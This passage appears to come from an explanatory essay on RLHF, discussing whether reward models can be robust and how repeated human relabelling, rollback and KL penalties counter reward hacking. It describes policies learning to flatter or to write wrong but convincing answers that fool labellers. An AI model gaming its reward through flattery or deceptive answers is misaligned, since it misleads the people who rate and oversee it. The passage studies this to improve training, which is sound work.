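Another commenter doubted that a robust scorer always exists. A tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business succeeds, so the boundary between good and bad plans may be too intricate to learn. Someone replied that a boundary doesn't have to be smooth to be learnable. Some answers, such as computer programs, do pose this difficulty because changing one character can matter.

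Defenders of RLHF can reply that a reward model only needs to score the current policy's outputs correctly, because developers release the policy and not the reward model. Bakshi and Bose's covariance identity supports this, because it depends only on how the true and proxy rewards vary together across those outputs.

Repeated relabelling is meant to keep the learned reward positively correlated with human preferences as the policy changes. Developers train the policy for a while, collect pairs of its new answers, ask people which are better, retrain the reward model on the results, and repeat the process. If the policy has learned to flatter because flattery scores well, the new pairs will include flattering bad answers that people rank below plain good ones. A stricter version returns the policy to its last approved state after each correction, so that it keeps nothing it learned from a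 mistaken reward, but this requires more training.

How well this works depends on how far each correction generalizes. If a few hundred comparisons train the reward model to score flattery lower in general, people can keep up with the policy. If every new form of flattery needs its own labels, the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. A KL penalty slows changes in the policy, which gives people more time.

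Relabelling also depends on people recognizing bad answers. If the policy learns to write wrong but convincing answers, each round of labels reinforces the error. Close comparisons are difficult even without deception, as the many ties in the human rankings of the robot arm's plans showed.

Even successful relabelling doesn't ensure that the reward model's highest-scoring outputs are good. It corrects the scores of answers that successive policies have produced, but strings that none of them would write can keep their high scores. A developer who reuses the finished reward model with a new policy or a stronger search would need to check it again.
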